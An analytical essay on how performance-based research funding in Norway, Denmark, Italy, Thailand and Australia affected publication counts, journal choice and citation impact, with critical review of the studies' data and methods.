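Researchers may respond to being counted and compared, and hardly at all to the money attached. The cases of the Swedish universities and the Norwegian college that wanted university status support this interpretation, since none of them had much national money to gain from points. Norwegian output also kept rising while the value of a point fell, although research budgets were growing too.

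The comparison between the two neighboring Norwegian faculties doesn't isolate the effect of money. The departments that earned eight times as much per point cared far more about points, but they also had less external funding to fall back on, and a dean who quadruples a payment also shows staff what he wants. *The missing link* (2019), a study of university managers, lists financial incentives, competing indicators and local culture among the conditions that affect how strongly managers apply a national system.

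The contrast between signal and money is also partly false, because a permanent job or a day a week for research is a large material reward. The ministry paid only 3,000 euros per point, but a hiring committee using the same points could decide whether someone had an academic career. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the national sum is a poor guide to the strength of the incentive, because managers decide what else depends on the points.

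Academics who feel pressure don't necessarily act on it, since they complain about many things that leave their work unchanged. Henriksen also found it hard to separate the indicator's influence from that of a general publish-or-perish culture. In *Accountability in context*, a study of the arts faculty at Uppsala, Hammarfelt and de Rijcke called it striking how rarely anyone had examined actual changes in research practice. The Norwegian evaluators saw no undesirable behavior in the national publication data, but they thought that local use of the indicator could still harm job satisfaction and might influence new researchers more than established ones.

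The objection does not apply to the channels themselves, since budget rules, job advertisements and lists of names exist regardless of how anyone feels about them. Self-reports can also understate influence, as when the postdoctoral researcher at first denied any. But interviews cannot show how much people changed their behaviour. One of Henriksen's political scientists had ruled out journals with a similar impact factor because they were not on level 2. The indicator did affect the choice of journal, but the article may have been the same wherever it appeared.

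## The effect on the number of papers

Between 2004, the first year whose publications earned money, and 2012, the total number of publication points in Norway rose by 82 percent. The amount of research did not necessarily grow as much. If a department registers 10 papers in one year and 18 a few years later, it may have completed eight more studies, or it may have done the same ten studies and split eight of them into two papers each. Colleagues who previously only taught may have started to publish, which adds research but perhaps makes teaching worse. Or a librarian may have found eight papers that researchers would never have bothered to register, in which case the department is publishing no more than before.

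The number of reported papers could rise because researchers register their work more fully, split their studies into more papers, or because more people publish. The ministry pays the same in every case, but the data can be used to partly distinguish between them. Better registration cannot raise the number of papers in Web of Science, which indexes journals regardless of what Norwegian researchers register. Splitting studies should raise the number of papers per active researcher, whereas more people starting to publish should raise the number of researchers with at least one publication.

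### Norway from 2004 to 2012

The *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* reports all of these figures.

| Measure | Change from 2004 to 2012 |
|---|---|
| Publication points | +82% |
| Papers in Web of Science | +69% |
| Researchers with a publication that year | Almost tripled |
| Research and development staff (from 2005) | About +21% |
| Level 1 publications per publishing researcher | +20% |
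| Level 2 publications per publishing researcher | +10% |
| Points per publishing researcher | −9% |

Most of the growth came from people who had no registered publication at the start. Their exact number is uncertain because the figures are not fully consistent. Total points equal the number of publishing researchers times the average points each earns, so if points per head fell by 9 percent and the total rose by 82 percent, the number of publishing researchers should have doubled (1.82/0.91 = 2), not almost tripled. The figures may cover different institutions, since hospitals and research institutes joined the common database in 2008. Even a doubling would far exceed the growth in staff.

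Some of these people had probably published before. Universities had kept poor records before the indicator, so some researchers may have been slow to start registering their work. Registration cannot explain the 69 percent rise in Web of Science papers, but the database was also adding journals, which may explain part of it.

The averages per researcher are harder to interpret. Publications per researcher rose while points per researcher fell, and the evaluators thought the most likely reason was more collaboration. Suppose two colleagues each write one level 1 article a year alone, earning one point each. If they start signing both articles together, each has two publications but still one point, and their university publishes no more than before. If they also add a co-author from elsewhere, their points fall. Part of the 20 percent rise in level 1 publications may therefore come from researchers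 adding their names to each other's papers. However, researchers who have just begun to publish usually have only one paper, which lowers the average, so established researchers may have increased their output by more than the table shows.

The evaluators found no evidence that researchers were splitting their studies into several papers ("salami publishing"). Citation impact stayed flat, at a fairly low level by international standards. If Norwegian researchers had published many fragmentary or hasty papers, the average paper would probably have attracted fewer citations. But the citation analysis covered only articles in international journals, so it provides little information about books or articles in Norwegian. The evaluators also accepted that some individuals had behaved badly, though not enough of them to affect national trends.

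They were asked whether the indicator had stimulated more and better research. They answered that it had probably increased the amount of research but not its quality, at least when measured by citations. This did not surprise them, since the two levels were mainly meant to prevent harm.

### Budgets and earlier growth

Norwegian research had other reasons to grow besides the indicator. The number of Web of Science papers was already rising before the indicator existed, and research funding increased sharply over the same years. The evaluators thought the extra money could explain only part of the rise, because points had grown considerably faster than resources. This argument is weaker than it looks, because better registration of publications would also make points grow faster than resources.

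Earlier growth could account for a large part of the increase. A rise of 69 percent over eight years is about 6.8 percent a year. If output had been growing by 5 percent a year before 2004 and had continued at that rate, it would have risen by 48 percent by 2012. The indicator could then have added at most 21 of the 69 percentage points, and some of those may have been due to the new funding. If the earlier growth rate had been 6.8 percent, its continuation would account for the whole increase.

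Comparing Norway with another country would help narrow this down, but the evaluators' main figures measure changes within Norway. Where the growth took place is better evidence that the indicator mattered.

### Where publishing had been weak

The large universities' share of the points declined, and some of the money moved to smaller institutions. The indicator seemed to matter most to fields and departments where academic publishing had previously played a minor role. The evaluators argue that this is because research-intensive universities were already preoccupied with publishing, so a small payment gave them little reason to change.

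An effect of the indicator would explain this pattern better than a general rise in budgets would, but there are other explanations. The state college that wanted to become a university had a reason to publish more, whatever the ministry paid. The old rule for sharing credit put universities with large medical schools at a disadvantage. As collaboration increased, that rule may have made them fall behind even if their researchers published as much as ever.

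A second case is Italy, whose first national assessment of research quality, the VQR, began in late 2011. The government used the results to divide 13 percent of universities' core funding in 2013, a share that later rose to 25 percent. *The different responses of universities to introduction of performance-based research funding* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2021) compared universities' performance in 2007–2011 and 2013–2017. It covered about 30,900 professors in the first period and 28,000 in the second, in the sciences, medicine, engineering and psychology. The gap between universities narrowed, mainly because the lowest performers improved so much, and universities in the south gained the most.

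The Italian rules gave professors who published little a particular reason to publish more. The first VQR asked for up to three works from each professor and took off half a point for every missing one. Panels gave an excellent work 1 point and a work from the bottom half of the international scale 0 points. If a professor had only two works, even a poor third one therefore gained the university half a point by replacing a −0.5 with a 0. An eleventh paper from a professor with ten added nothing unless it was better than one of the three already chosen. Anyone who expected similar rules in the next round would have pressed the colleagues who published least to publish more.

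Still, Abramo and D'Angelo measured relative performance, so their study cannot show that Italy published more because of the VQR. A university can rise in the ranking while its output falls, as long as the output of others falls further. Their measure also combines the number of papers with citations and author shares. They chose a relative comparison partly because they considered isolating the effect on absolute performance a "formidable task".

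A university that came last in the first period may have had a few unlucky years, and it would tend to recover without any reform. But some other university would then have bad luck and fall to the bottom, so luck does not easily explain why the universities' averages moved closer together. The number of professors also fell by 9 percent. If the weakest universities lost mainly people who published little, their averages would have risen without anyone writing more.

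Neither the Norwegian nor the Italian case has a proper comparison group, but the two countries used very different rules, and in both, those who had published least responded most. This makes it more believable that such funding moves people from publishing nothing to publishing something. There is much less evidence that it makes active researchers more productive.

### Does the effect fade?

Schneider told Dalland that indicators of this kind usually create a shock at first, but that people then adapt, aim for the indicator itself and dilute its effect. He was giving his expert judgment in an interview about the Danish system, and gave no figures for Danish output. Abramo and D'Angelo report a similar finding from a study of 18 countries by Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in which the effect on the number of publications was positive but temporary.

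In Norway, by contrast, output grew fairly steadily from 2004 to 2012, with no sign of slowing. The evaluators found this remarkable because the value of a point fell considerably over the same period, continually weakening the financial incentive.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "fading" means. For example, a country's output might grow by 4 percent a year until it introduces an indicator. Over the next two years, researchers raise their output by an extra 10 percent in total, and then growth returns to 4 percent. The indicator no longer affects growth, but the country continues to publish 10 percent more than it would have without it. The effect would fade completely only if output fell back to its old path.

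This does not explain why Norwegian growth stayed so steady. The incentive may have spread slowly, as one department after another adopted targets and rankings based on points. Or the indicator may have had little to do with the growth, which would then have continued even as the payment shrank. So the steady growth is at least as good a reason to doubt that the indicator had an effect as to think the effect lasted.

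### Norwegian output since the money stopped

If paying universities for publications had kept output up, output should have fallen after the payments stopped. Publications from 2023 were the first to earn universities nothing, but research usually takes a year or two to be published, so an effect was unlikely to appear before 2024.

The long growth ended before that. The national number of publication points rose by 5 percent in 2020 and 8 percent in 2021, fell by 6 percent in 2022 and barely changed in 2023, according to Aksnes and Koch (2026) in *Forskning i krisetid*, a study of how the pandemic affected Norwegian research. Universities were still paid for what they published in 2022. Aksnes and Koch consider the pandemic a likely major cause of the fall, since the number of staff-years in research was still increasing. In a survey, 40 percent of researchers said the pandemic had left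 them less time to concentrate on research, although a third said it had left them more.

Output fell again in 2024, by between 3 and 5 percent in all sectors, according to the Research Council of Norway's presentation *Lansering av Indikatorrapporten 2025* (Forskningsrådet, 2025). Research institutes and hospitals still earned money for publications, while universities did not. If the loss of the payment had caused the fall, universities should have done clearly worse than the other two. Universities did not do worse in 2023 either, when their points rose by 1 percent, while those of the institutes were unchanged and those of the hospitals fell by 2 percent.

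The comparison is imperfect because most hospital publications also have a university author. If university researchers had published less, the hospitals' figures would have fallen too. This overlap could easily hide a small effect but would be less likely to hide a large one.

Universities also had less money and fewer staff. Haugen, Holme and Rabben (2025), in *Tilstandsrapport for høyere utdanning 2025*, the official annual report on higher education, found that the sector's income had fallen slightly in real terms for three years in a row. Its inflation-adjusted spending on research and development fell from 28.0 billion kroner in 2019 to 26.5 billion in 2023. *Teikn og tal i tida* (2026), a University of Bergen newsletter, reported that academic staff-years in 2024 were 4 percent below the 2022 level. A fall of 3 to 5 percent in publications is about what one would expect from the smaller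 staff alone.

Bergen's own figures show why a single university proves little. Its preliminary count for 2024 was down 3 percent in publications and 4 percent in points, according to UiB (2025). The university's library listed several possible causes, among them the pandemic, the economic situation, a larger number of co-authors and the debate about quantity and quality in publishing. For 2025, UiB (2026) compared Norway's four largest producers of points:

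| University | Change in points, 2024 to 2025 | Change in publications |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | +4% | Stable |
| Tromsø | +5% | +1% |
| NTNU (Trondheim) | −2% | −3% |
| Bergen | −3% | −2% |

Bergen's points have been falling since 2021, mostly because its share of the authors on its publications has dropped. A background paper for the university's research committee, also by UiB (2026), reported this drop and found that the number of publications in 2022–2025 was not much lower than in 2018–2020. Points per academic post fell from 1.61 in 2021 to 1.40 in 2025, although they rose slightly from 2024 to 2025.

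Some papers may now be going unregistered, which would distort the count in the opposite direction from 2004. Authors and universities have less reason to register a paper when it no longer brings in money. Bergen's library asked whether coverage was still as complete after the funding change. In Denmark, Schneider used to get an email three months before the deadline reminding him to register his publications, but the emails stopped after the freeze. Norway also replaced its national research database during 2025, which delayed the official figures and made some of them incomplete. Universities report each year's publications the following spring, so there is no count for 2026 yet.

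Even complete figures would measure only the effect of losing the ministry's payment, because departments can still use points to set targets or negotiate salaries.

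## The effect on where papers are published

A university can raise its score without publishing more papers. Under the Norwegian weights, publishing an article in a level 2 journal instead of a level 1 journal adds two points, the same as publishing two more level 1 articles.

Researchers can respond to such weights in different ways. A computer scientist who usually presents her work at conferences may send it to a journal because the formula gives journal articles more weight. A biologist may try a leading journal before settling for an ordinary one. An engineer may look up which journals qualify for the higher weight and choose the one most likely to accept his paper. The biologist and the engineer may each add one article to the national count for leading journals, although only the biologist aimed as high as she could.

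### Journals and conferences in Denmark

The Danish indicator at first gave fewer points for conference papers than it did later. For work from 2008 to 2012, a conference paper earned 0.75 points, while even an article in a level 1 journal earned 1. Ingwersen and Larsen (2014), in *Influence of a performance indicator on Danish research production and citation impact*, examined how each publication type changed over those years, leaving out books and the humanities. Their main counts come from the Danish research agency's statistics on publications that earned points. They estimated the 2008 figures from the points, so 2009 is the safer starting year.

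| Publication type | 2008 (estimate) | 2009 | 2012 | Change from 2008 | Change from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 articles | 7,188 | 7,675 | 9,810 | +36% | +28% |
| Level 2 articles | 4,089 | 4,196 | 5,593 | +37% | +33% |
| Proceedings papers and some book chapters | 2,453 | 2,798 | 2,410 | −2% | −14% |

Ingwersen and Larsen report that the number of articles in leading (level 2) journals grew 37 percent from 2009 to 2012, but that percentage is correct only if growth is measured from the 2008 estimate. They credit the indicator with speeding up the rise. However, the number of articles in ordinary (level 1) journals grew almost as fast, and level 2 journals published 36 percent of all Danish articles in both 2008 and 2012.

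Science and technology was an exception, with level 2 articles rising by 46 percent and level 1 articles by 29 percent between 2009 and 2012. In medicine, level 2 articles rose by 16 percent and level 1 articles by 24 percent, and in the social sciences the increases were 23 and 37 percent. A level 2 article earned three times as much as a level 1 article in every field, so the weights alone cannot explain why only one area moved toward leading journals. Ingwersen and Larsen think social scientists replaced proceedings papers with level 1 articles, which would raise the level 1 count without anyone publishing less in leading journals.

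Norway looks similar. Earlier studies that Ingwersen and Larsen cite found 55 percent more level 2 articles in 2009 than in 2005. But the Norwegian evaluators reported that level 1 publications per publishing researcher grew twice as fast as level 2 publications between 2004 and 2012.

The evidence that researchers left conferences is also weaker than it first appears. The number of Danish proceedings papers in Web of Science fell 36 percent between 2009 and 2011, from 1,488 to 956, but the agency's count, which includes some book chapters, fell only 14 percent. Web of Science had been cutting its coverage of conferences worldwide since 2006, so its figures alone are a poor measure of whether Danish researchers were leaving them. By 2011 it contained 93 percent of the Danish journal articles in the agency's count but only 40 percent of the proceedings papers and chapters.

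According to the agency's data, the fall from 2009 to 2012 was only 6 percent in both science and technology and the social sciences. In medicine it was 66 percent, from a small starting number. The universities' shares of the total imply that the number of these papers fell from about 590 to 310 at the University of Copenhagen and from about 260 to 100 at the University of Southern Denmark. Together, these two universities account for the whole national decline. Aalborg University increased its output from about 580 to 630 under the same weights. The lower rate may have hastened the end of conference publishing where few researchers depended on it, but it did not make the universities that published most of these papers stop.

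Ingwersen and Larsen have no comparison country, so they cannot show what Danish researchers would have done without the indicator. Level 2 journals may have accepted more articles from all countries in those years. Denmark's share of Web of Science rose from a steady 0.8 percent up to 2008 to almost 1 percent, but this measures how many papers were published, not where. A better test would apply the Danish list to articles from a similar country, such as the Netherlands, and see whether the level 2 share changed in the same way.

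### Just above the line in Thailand

The Danish counts group all level 2 journals together, so they cannot show whether a researcher aimed for the best journal or chose the easiest one on that higher level. That requires knowing how each journal ranks within the level.

In *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?*, the economist Nattavudh Powdthavee used such a ranking to study Thailand, where many universities base rewards on which quarter of the ranking a journal falls in. Chulalongkorn University, for example, offers up to 500,000 baht (about $15,000) in support for an article in a top-quarter journal and up to 300,000 baht for one in the second quarter. The maximum is therefore the same for a journal at the 76th percentile as for one at the 99th, but 200,000 baht higher than for one at the 74th. Norway's two levels create a similar step, since the least selective level 2 journal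 earns as many points as the most selective one.

Powdthavee used bunching, a method economists developed to study taxes. If a tax rate jumps at a certain income level, an unusual number of people may report incomes just below that level. He looked for the same pattern in 149,402 papers by researchers in Thailand from 2016 to 2025.

1. Sort the papers by the percentile of the journal that published them.
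2. Draw a smooth curve through the numbers of papers between the 60th and 90th percentiles, ignoring those within five points of the 75th, where the top quarter begins.
3. Read off the curve how many papers one would expect between the 75th and 80th percentiles if the line made no difference.
4. Subtract that number from the actual count.

For 2016–2019, he could not distinguish the surplus of papers just above the line from zero. For 2020–2025, after the reform, he found about 1,575 more papers there than the curve predicted.

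Powdthavee describes this surplus as 92 percent more papers than expected, but he also reports that it makes up 15.6 percent of the papers in the band. The band must then have held about 10,100 papers when the curve predicted about 8,500, an excess of roughly 18 percent. The 92 and 18 percent figures are consistent if the first compares the surplus from all five percentile points with the number expected at a single point. Either way, the extra papers amount to 3.2 percent of all Thai articles in top-quarter journals during those years.

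After 2019, Powdthavee's measure of bunching (the surplus divided by the expected number of papers per percentile point) rose by 1.06 in Thailand and fell by only 0.04 in Singapore, where universities do not organize rewards around quarters of the ranking. The difference-in-differences estimate is 1.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.68. It stayed positive when he changed the shape of the curve and the range of percentiles.

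Singapore is an imperfect comparison, though. Top-quarter journals published 81 percent of its papers and 48 percent of Thailand's, so the line probably mattered to fewer Singaporean authors. In both periods, Singapore also had fewer papers just above the line than the smooth curve predicts. The shortfall was about as many papers as half a percentile point would normally contain, more than chance would easily explain. Nobody there had a reason to avoid those journals, so the curve can evidently be wrong by that much for reasons unrelated to rewards.

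Malaysia raises a bigger problem, because the measure rose more there than in Thailand, from −0.81 before 2019 to 0.98 afterward, although Malaysia had no comparable reform in 2019. With Malaysia as the comparison country, the same subtraction would have made the Thai reform appear to reduce bunching. Powdthavee thinks that Malaysia's publication targets, which are more than a decade old, gradually became more important. Alternatively, a few very large journals popular in both countries may have moved to just above the line around 2020. A list of the journals in the band would help to settle this.

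Another result supports the explanation based on rewards. Before 2019, a surplus of Thai papers appeared in journals just above the line between the third and second quarters of the ranking, and afterward this surplus disappeared. We would expect this if universities no longer considered second-quarter journals good enough, but Powdthavee urges caution because the estimates at this line are unstable.

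He had publicly registered his hypotheses and methods before the analysis, which limits a researcher's freedom to pick whichever method gives the most striking result. But he later made an important change to how he ranked journals. He had planned to rank them within broad subject groups, using the papers in his own sample. The resulting quarters often disagreed with the official ones, so he switched to the official ranking and gave each journal its percentile in its best subject category. The change makes sense because universities pay according to the official ranking. But the main result therefore depends on a measure he adopted after filing the plan, so preregistration offers less protection here than it normally would.

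Even if rewards caused the surplus, the effect on quality is unclear. Some of the 1,575 papers may have come from authors who would otherwise have published in weaker journals and who worked harder to qualify for a reward. Others may have come from authors who could have published in stronger journals but had no financial reason to try. Powdthavee did not observe where authors first submitted their papers or compare the papers' citations or methods.

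Some academics create an easier venue instead of looking for one. In *Incentivising, excluding, and enduring*, Dagienė, Larivière and colleagues (2026) studied Lithuania's funding system from 2005 to 2022 and found cycles of gaming, including the multiplication of domestic journals, followed by government countermeasures. Norway limits how much of a venue's content can come from one institution, which blocks the crudest version of this practice. A formula that pays a flat rate for any indexed journal sets the lowest threshold. Linda Butler found that under Australia's flat rate, output grew most in lower-impact journals.

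### What authors do when a ranking changes

When a committee reclassifies a journal, the journal's editors, reviewers and readers stay much the same at first. If authors then begin to avoid it, they are probably responding to the classification. *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* cites three studies of such changes, two from Britain and one from China.

Śpiewanowski and Talavera (2021) found that after a British ranking of business and economics journals was revised in 2015, economists in Britain became significantly less likely to publish in downgraded journals and shifted toward upgraded ones. Hudson (2024) followed business schools from 2011 to 2021 and found disproportionately large increases in British articles in journals that had moved up. In China, Sun and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences and found that downgraded journals published substantially fewer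 papers.

Committees may downgrade journals that are already getting worse, and authors might have left those journals anyway. This is less of a problem for Hudson's result if authors in other countries, whose employers do not use the British list, had the same information about the journals. The three studies are also consistent with what Danish economists told Henriksen about "bad twos" that did not help with promotion. Together they are better evidence that lists influence the choice of journal than the Danish totals are. But an author who switches between two similar journals may change only the paper's formatting.

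### Conferences and journals in computer science

In most fields, a formula that favors journals matches what researchers already value. Computer scientists, however, often treat a conference paper as the final report on their work. They submit a full manuscript, several outside reviewers assess it, and it often appears in less than half the time a journal would take. When Australia's government listed venues for its research assessment in 2010, computer science accounted for 76 percent of the conferences and 4 percent of the journals.

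Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, combined the Australian grades with citation data for 195,513 conference papers and 108,600 journal papers from 2007 to 2011. They took the top conference grade from an older list by an Australian computer science association, because the government's list had no separate grade for elite conferences. For papers of at least five pages, the average numbers of citations were:

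| Grade of venue | Journals | Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| A | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Suppose a grade C journal was on level 1 in Denmark before 2013. A typical article there had 2.6 citations and would have earned 1 point, while a typical A* conference paper had 9.5 citations and would have earned 0.75 points. A department that followed the formula would have told its staff to prefer the journal.

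Paying the journal rate for every conference paper would overpay for many of them. Only 45 of the 630 conferences were in the top grade, and two-thirds of the conference papers appeared at grade B or C conferences, which were cited less than journals of the same grade. A formula therefore needs to distinguish between conferences as well as between journals. Citations also varied widely within each grade, especially among the top conferences, so a venue's grade is a poor guide to any single paper.

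An earlier study, *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science* (Freyne, Coyle and colleagues, 2010), was less favorable to conferences. It compared 15 conferences with 15 journals in artificial intelligence and machine learning, using 8,764 papers from around 2000 to 2003. The best conference scored 20 on the study's citation measure, while leading journals scored 30 or more. The researchers concluded that leading conferences matched mid-ranking journals and beat those in the bottom half. Vrettas and Sanderson covered later years and about 30 times as many venues, which may explain why their top conferences did better.

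The choice of database can also change whether conference or journal papers appear to be cited more. Vrettas and Sanderson describe one study that used Google Scholar and found more citations for conference papers, and another that used Web of Science and found more for journal papers. Web of Science covers journals much better than conferences, so a ministry that relies on it will undervalue computer science even if the ministry's formula treats conferences and journals equally.

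A conference's rejection rate would give committees only a rough guide to how often its papers are cited. Freyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between rejection rates and citations, so rejection rates account for less than a third of the variation. The main American conference on artificial intelligence scored 20 for citations and its European counterpart scored 7, although the two were equally selective.

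### Machine learning conferences on national lists

Denmark removed the penalty for conferences in 2013, when its committees began to give them levels and the corresponding points. In Norway's register, a conference cannot have its own entry, but the series that publishes its papers can, according to *additional criteria for some publication channels* from HK-dir, the directorate that now runs the register. The International Conference on Pattern Recognition has such a series, which was on level 1 in 2024 (HK-dir, *International Conference on Pattern Recognition*).

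Tying the level to the series can put very different papers in the same class. PMLR's *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* describes a single series, with one ISSN, for both conference and workshop papers. The series includes papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's most prestigious venues. If a register gives the whole series one level, an ICML paper earns no more than a workshop paper in another volume. Papers from some conferences would earn nothing, because HK-dir's *Criteria for level 1* excludes papers in proceedings that have no series and are published by the host institutions, so that the publisher can change from year to year.

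Finland's Publication Forum (JUFO), a similar national list with three levels above the basic register, does classify some conferences by name. Its computer science panel discussed the three leading machine learning conferences in May 2026 (JUFO, *Panel meeting (2) 19.5.2026*, 2026). NeurIPS and ICML were on level 3, the highest, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which dates from 2012, was still on level 1. Researchers had sent in seven proposals to raise it, one of which called its level "a huge injustice". The panel moved it to level 2.

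Part of the delay was procedural. In November 2023 the panel had postponed proposals for the higher levels until its next full review. The panel also had to limit the two higher levels to their existing total of 66 conferences, so raising one could leave less room for another.

The arguments for ICLR were mostly about prestige and citations. One proposal cited ICLR's h5-index of 362, compared with 371 for NeurIPS and 272 for ICML. This means that 362 of ICLR's papers from the past five years have at least 362 citations each. Vrettas and Sanderson had found that this measure, unlike average citations per paper, tends to favor venues that publish many papers, so it is a poor way to compare conferences of different sizes.

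According to another proposal, researchers commonly send a paper to AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, after the three leading conferences have rejected it. AISTATS was already on level 2. Until the panel's decision, a university that followed the Finnish levels would have given more credit for a paper that AISTATS accepted after ICLR had rejected it than for a paper that ICLR accepted.

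## The effect on citation impact

If researchers publish more of their work in journals that few people cite, their country's average citation impact should fall. Scholars have argued for two decades over whether this happened in Australia, which paid its universities as much for an article in an obscure journal as for one in *Nature*. The dispute matters outside Australia because, according to Schneider in *Publications or Citations*, the designers of the Norwegian system created its two levels partly to avoid repeating the Australian case.

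### Australia's flat rate

Australian universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and the government added publications to its research funding formula in 1995. *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004) gives the rates. A book counted as five units, and a chapter, refereed article or refereed conference paper as one. In 1996 the government divided A$32.1 million among 42,259 units, or A$761 per unit. By 2000 a unit was worth A$1,089. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

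The original claim comes from *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003). Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, the part of Web of Science covering the natural sciences, had grown by 25 percent in a decade. Its citation impact had meanwhile dropped from sixth among 11 wealthy countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. Butler attributed both trends to a growing "culture of evaluation", in which universities and departments were funded according to how much they published.

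To find out where the extra papers appeared, Butler sorted journals into quartiles by average citations and calculated what share of the papers in each quartile came from Australian universities. She repeated the sorting for every five-year window, so a journal could move between quartiles.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
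| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

She then looked for other explanations. In 1988 the government had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new universities accounted for less than a third of the growth. Staff numbers were rising no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organization, published in the same journals but were not subject to the formula. Their output had no turning point around 1993, so a worldwide change in publishing is an unlikely cause.

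Some Australians read the same figures as good news, since universities had also gained ground in the most cited journals. Both readings can be right. For example, a university might have 40 papers in well-cited journals, each with a citation score of 2, and 10 in little-cited journals, each with a score of 0.5, for an average of 1.7. If the first group grows by 28 percent, adding 11 papers, and the second doubles, adding 10, the average falls to 1.58, even though no paper is worse than before and the total score rises from 85 to 112.

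Butler replied to the optimists that the government had meant to reward quality, which publication counts do not measure. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but it does not settle whether Australian research became worse. The government suspected that it had, and in 1999 proposed dropping publications from the formula, but kept them after the universities objected.

### The 2017 reanalysis

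Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series and rejected her main conclusion. In their data, Australia's share of world output and its citation impact both rose after the reforms. They also tried to reconstruct Butler's original data and had trouble finding the decline she reported. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

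Butler answered that Australians had indeed published more in high-impact journals, but that their output in low-impact journals had grown faster. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) summarizes her reply and adds that she rejected any link between low-impact journals and low-quality papers. Her claim was therefore about where Australians published and how often others cited them, and is not evidence that their methods were careless.

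The two sides also used different kinds of measure. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) separates indicators of citation impact from those of journal prestige. In its regional data, citation impact rises with the number of publications, as van den Besselaar and colleagues would expect, while journal prestige can fall. If Australian academics wrote decent papers but sent them to modest journals, an analyst who graded the journals would see a decline, while one who counted citations might not.

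Counting rules alone can make a country's research appear to decline. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff attributed an earlier scare about British research to two choices analysts had made. They had credited Britain with only a fraction of each paper that had foreign co-authors, so Britain seemed to produce less as its researchers collaborated more. They had also used a fixed set of journals and missed the growth of new ones.

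### Which year the policy began

*When social scientists disagree* (Martin, 2017), a comment in the same journal issue, compares the two conclusions and asks how to explain the disagreement. *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?* (Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2019) cites another comment in that issue, Diana Hicks's *What year?*, on the difficulty of giving such a policy a single starting date and on other reforms, such as new recruitment policies, that are often introduced at the same time. Australia's policy has at least five possible starting dates.

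| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Individual universities adopted new ways of managing research |
| 1988 | Colleges and institutes of technology became universities |
| 1993 | Universities began reporting publications |
| 1995 | Publications entered the funding formula |
| 2001 | Formulas began to distribute almost three times as much money |

The fall from sixth to tenth place ended in 1993, two years before any university received money for a publication. If the policy began in 1995, it cannot have caused that fall, and the later rise in citation impact supports van den Besselaar and colleagues. If it began in the late 1980s, when Butler's two case-study universities changed how they managed research, the fall fits her account. But the cause would then be a general pressure to perform, not the national payment per paper, which came too late to have started the fall.

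Publishing delays make the problem worse. Research begun in response to the 1995 formula would often have appeared in 1997 or later and gathered most of its citations after that. Butler's figures stop in 2000, so they capture little of any effect the payments had on citations. A longer series can capture more, but it also covers the higher payments after 2001 and, from 2010, a new national assessment that used expert panels.

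Butler's comparison with hospitals and government laboratories is still good evidence that something specific to universities caused their extra papers to go disproportionately to less-cited journals. Her evidence that the formula lowered Australia's citation impact is weak, because the best-known part of the decline came before the formula. The reanalysis makes it hard to believe that the formula did lasting damage, but it does not show that the formula helped, since impact might have risen as much or more without it.

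### Whether Norway's weights prevented harm

Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared Australia's flat rate with Norway's weighted points. Norwegian output rose, but citation impact did not change. They found no sign that researchers were deliberately moving to the least cited journals, and concluded that Norway's experience differed from Australia's. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, describes the weights as the important difference between the two systems.

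The inference that Norway's weights prevented a decline in citation impact like Australia's depends on Australia having had a decline. The inference is appealing because an Australian academic gained nothing from trying a better journal, while a Norwegian one could triple her university's points by doing so. But van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argued that the evidence in the comparison contradicts its conclusion. If their reanalysis of Australia is right, citation impact rose under Australia's flat rate and did not change under Norway's weighted one, so a naive reader could just as well conclude that weights do harm.

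One country of each type is too few to support either conclusion. Norway's research budgets grew sharply after its reform, whereas Butler describes Australian university funding in the 1990s as extremely tight. Well-funded researchers can finish a study properly before they publish it, whatever the formula pays. Norway also had more room to improve, because its citation impact was well below Denmark's when it adopted the system.

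Norwegian publications grew faster on level 1 than on level 2, which resembles a mild version of the Australian pattern. But level 1 is much broader than Butler's least cited quarter of journals, so this is compatible with the finding that Norwegians did not turn to the weakest journals in large numbers.

Comparing a country before and after it changes its own rules is a cleaner test, because its universities, languages and traditions stay roughly the same. Britain changed its rules several times. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) describes a study by Henk Moed, who found that total publications increased after 1992, when the assessment required paper counts. After 1996, when it emphasized quality, researchers moved toward journals with more citations. Between 1997 and 2000 they collaborated more, which increased the apparent number of active researchers. These findings support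 the idea that weights influence where researchers send their papers, but they don't show that a flat rate makes the papers worse.

### Thirty-one countries

Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo tried to get beyond single cases with data on 31 countries from 1996 to 2016. By their count, 18 had some form of performance-based funding and 13 did not. They used a form of difference-in-differences in which each country has its own baseline and the reform can have both an immediate effect and one that changes over time:

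y = a + bR + c(R × s) + dt + e

Here y is a country's result in a given year, a is its baseline, and t is the trend that all countries share. R is 0 before the reform and 1 afterward, s is the number of years since the reform, and e covers everything else. The estimated effect after s years is b + cs.

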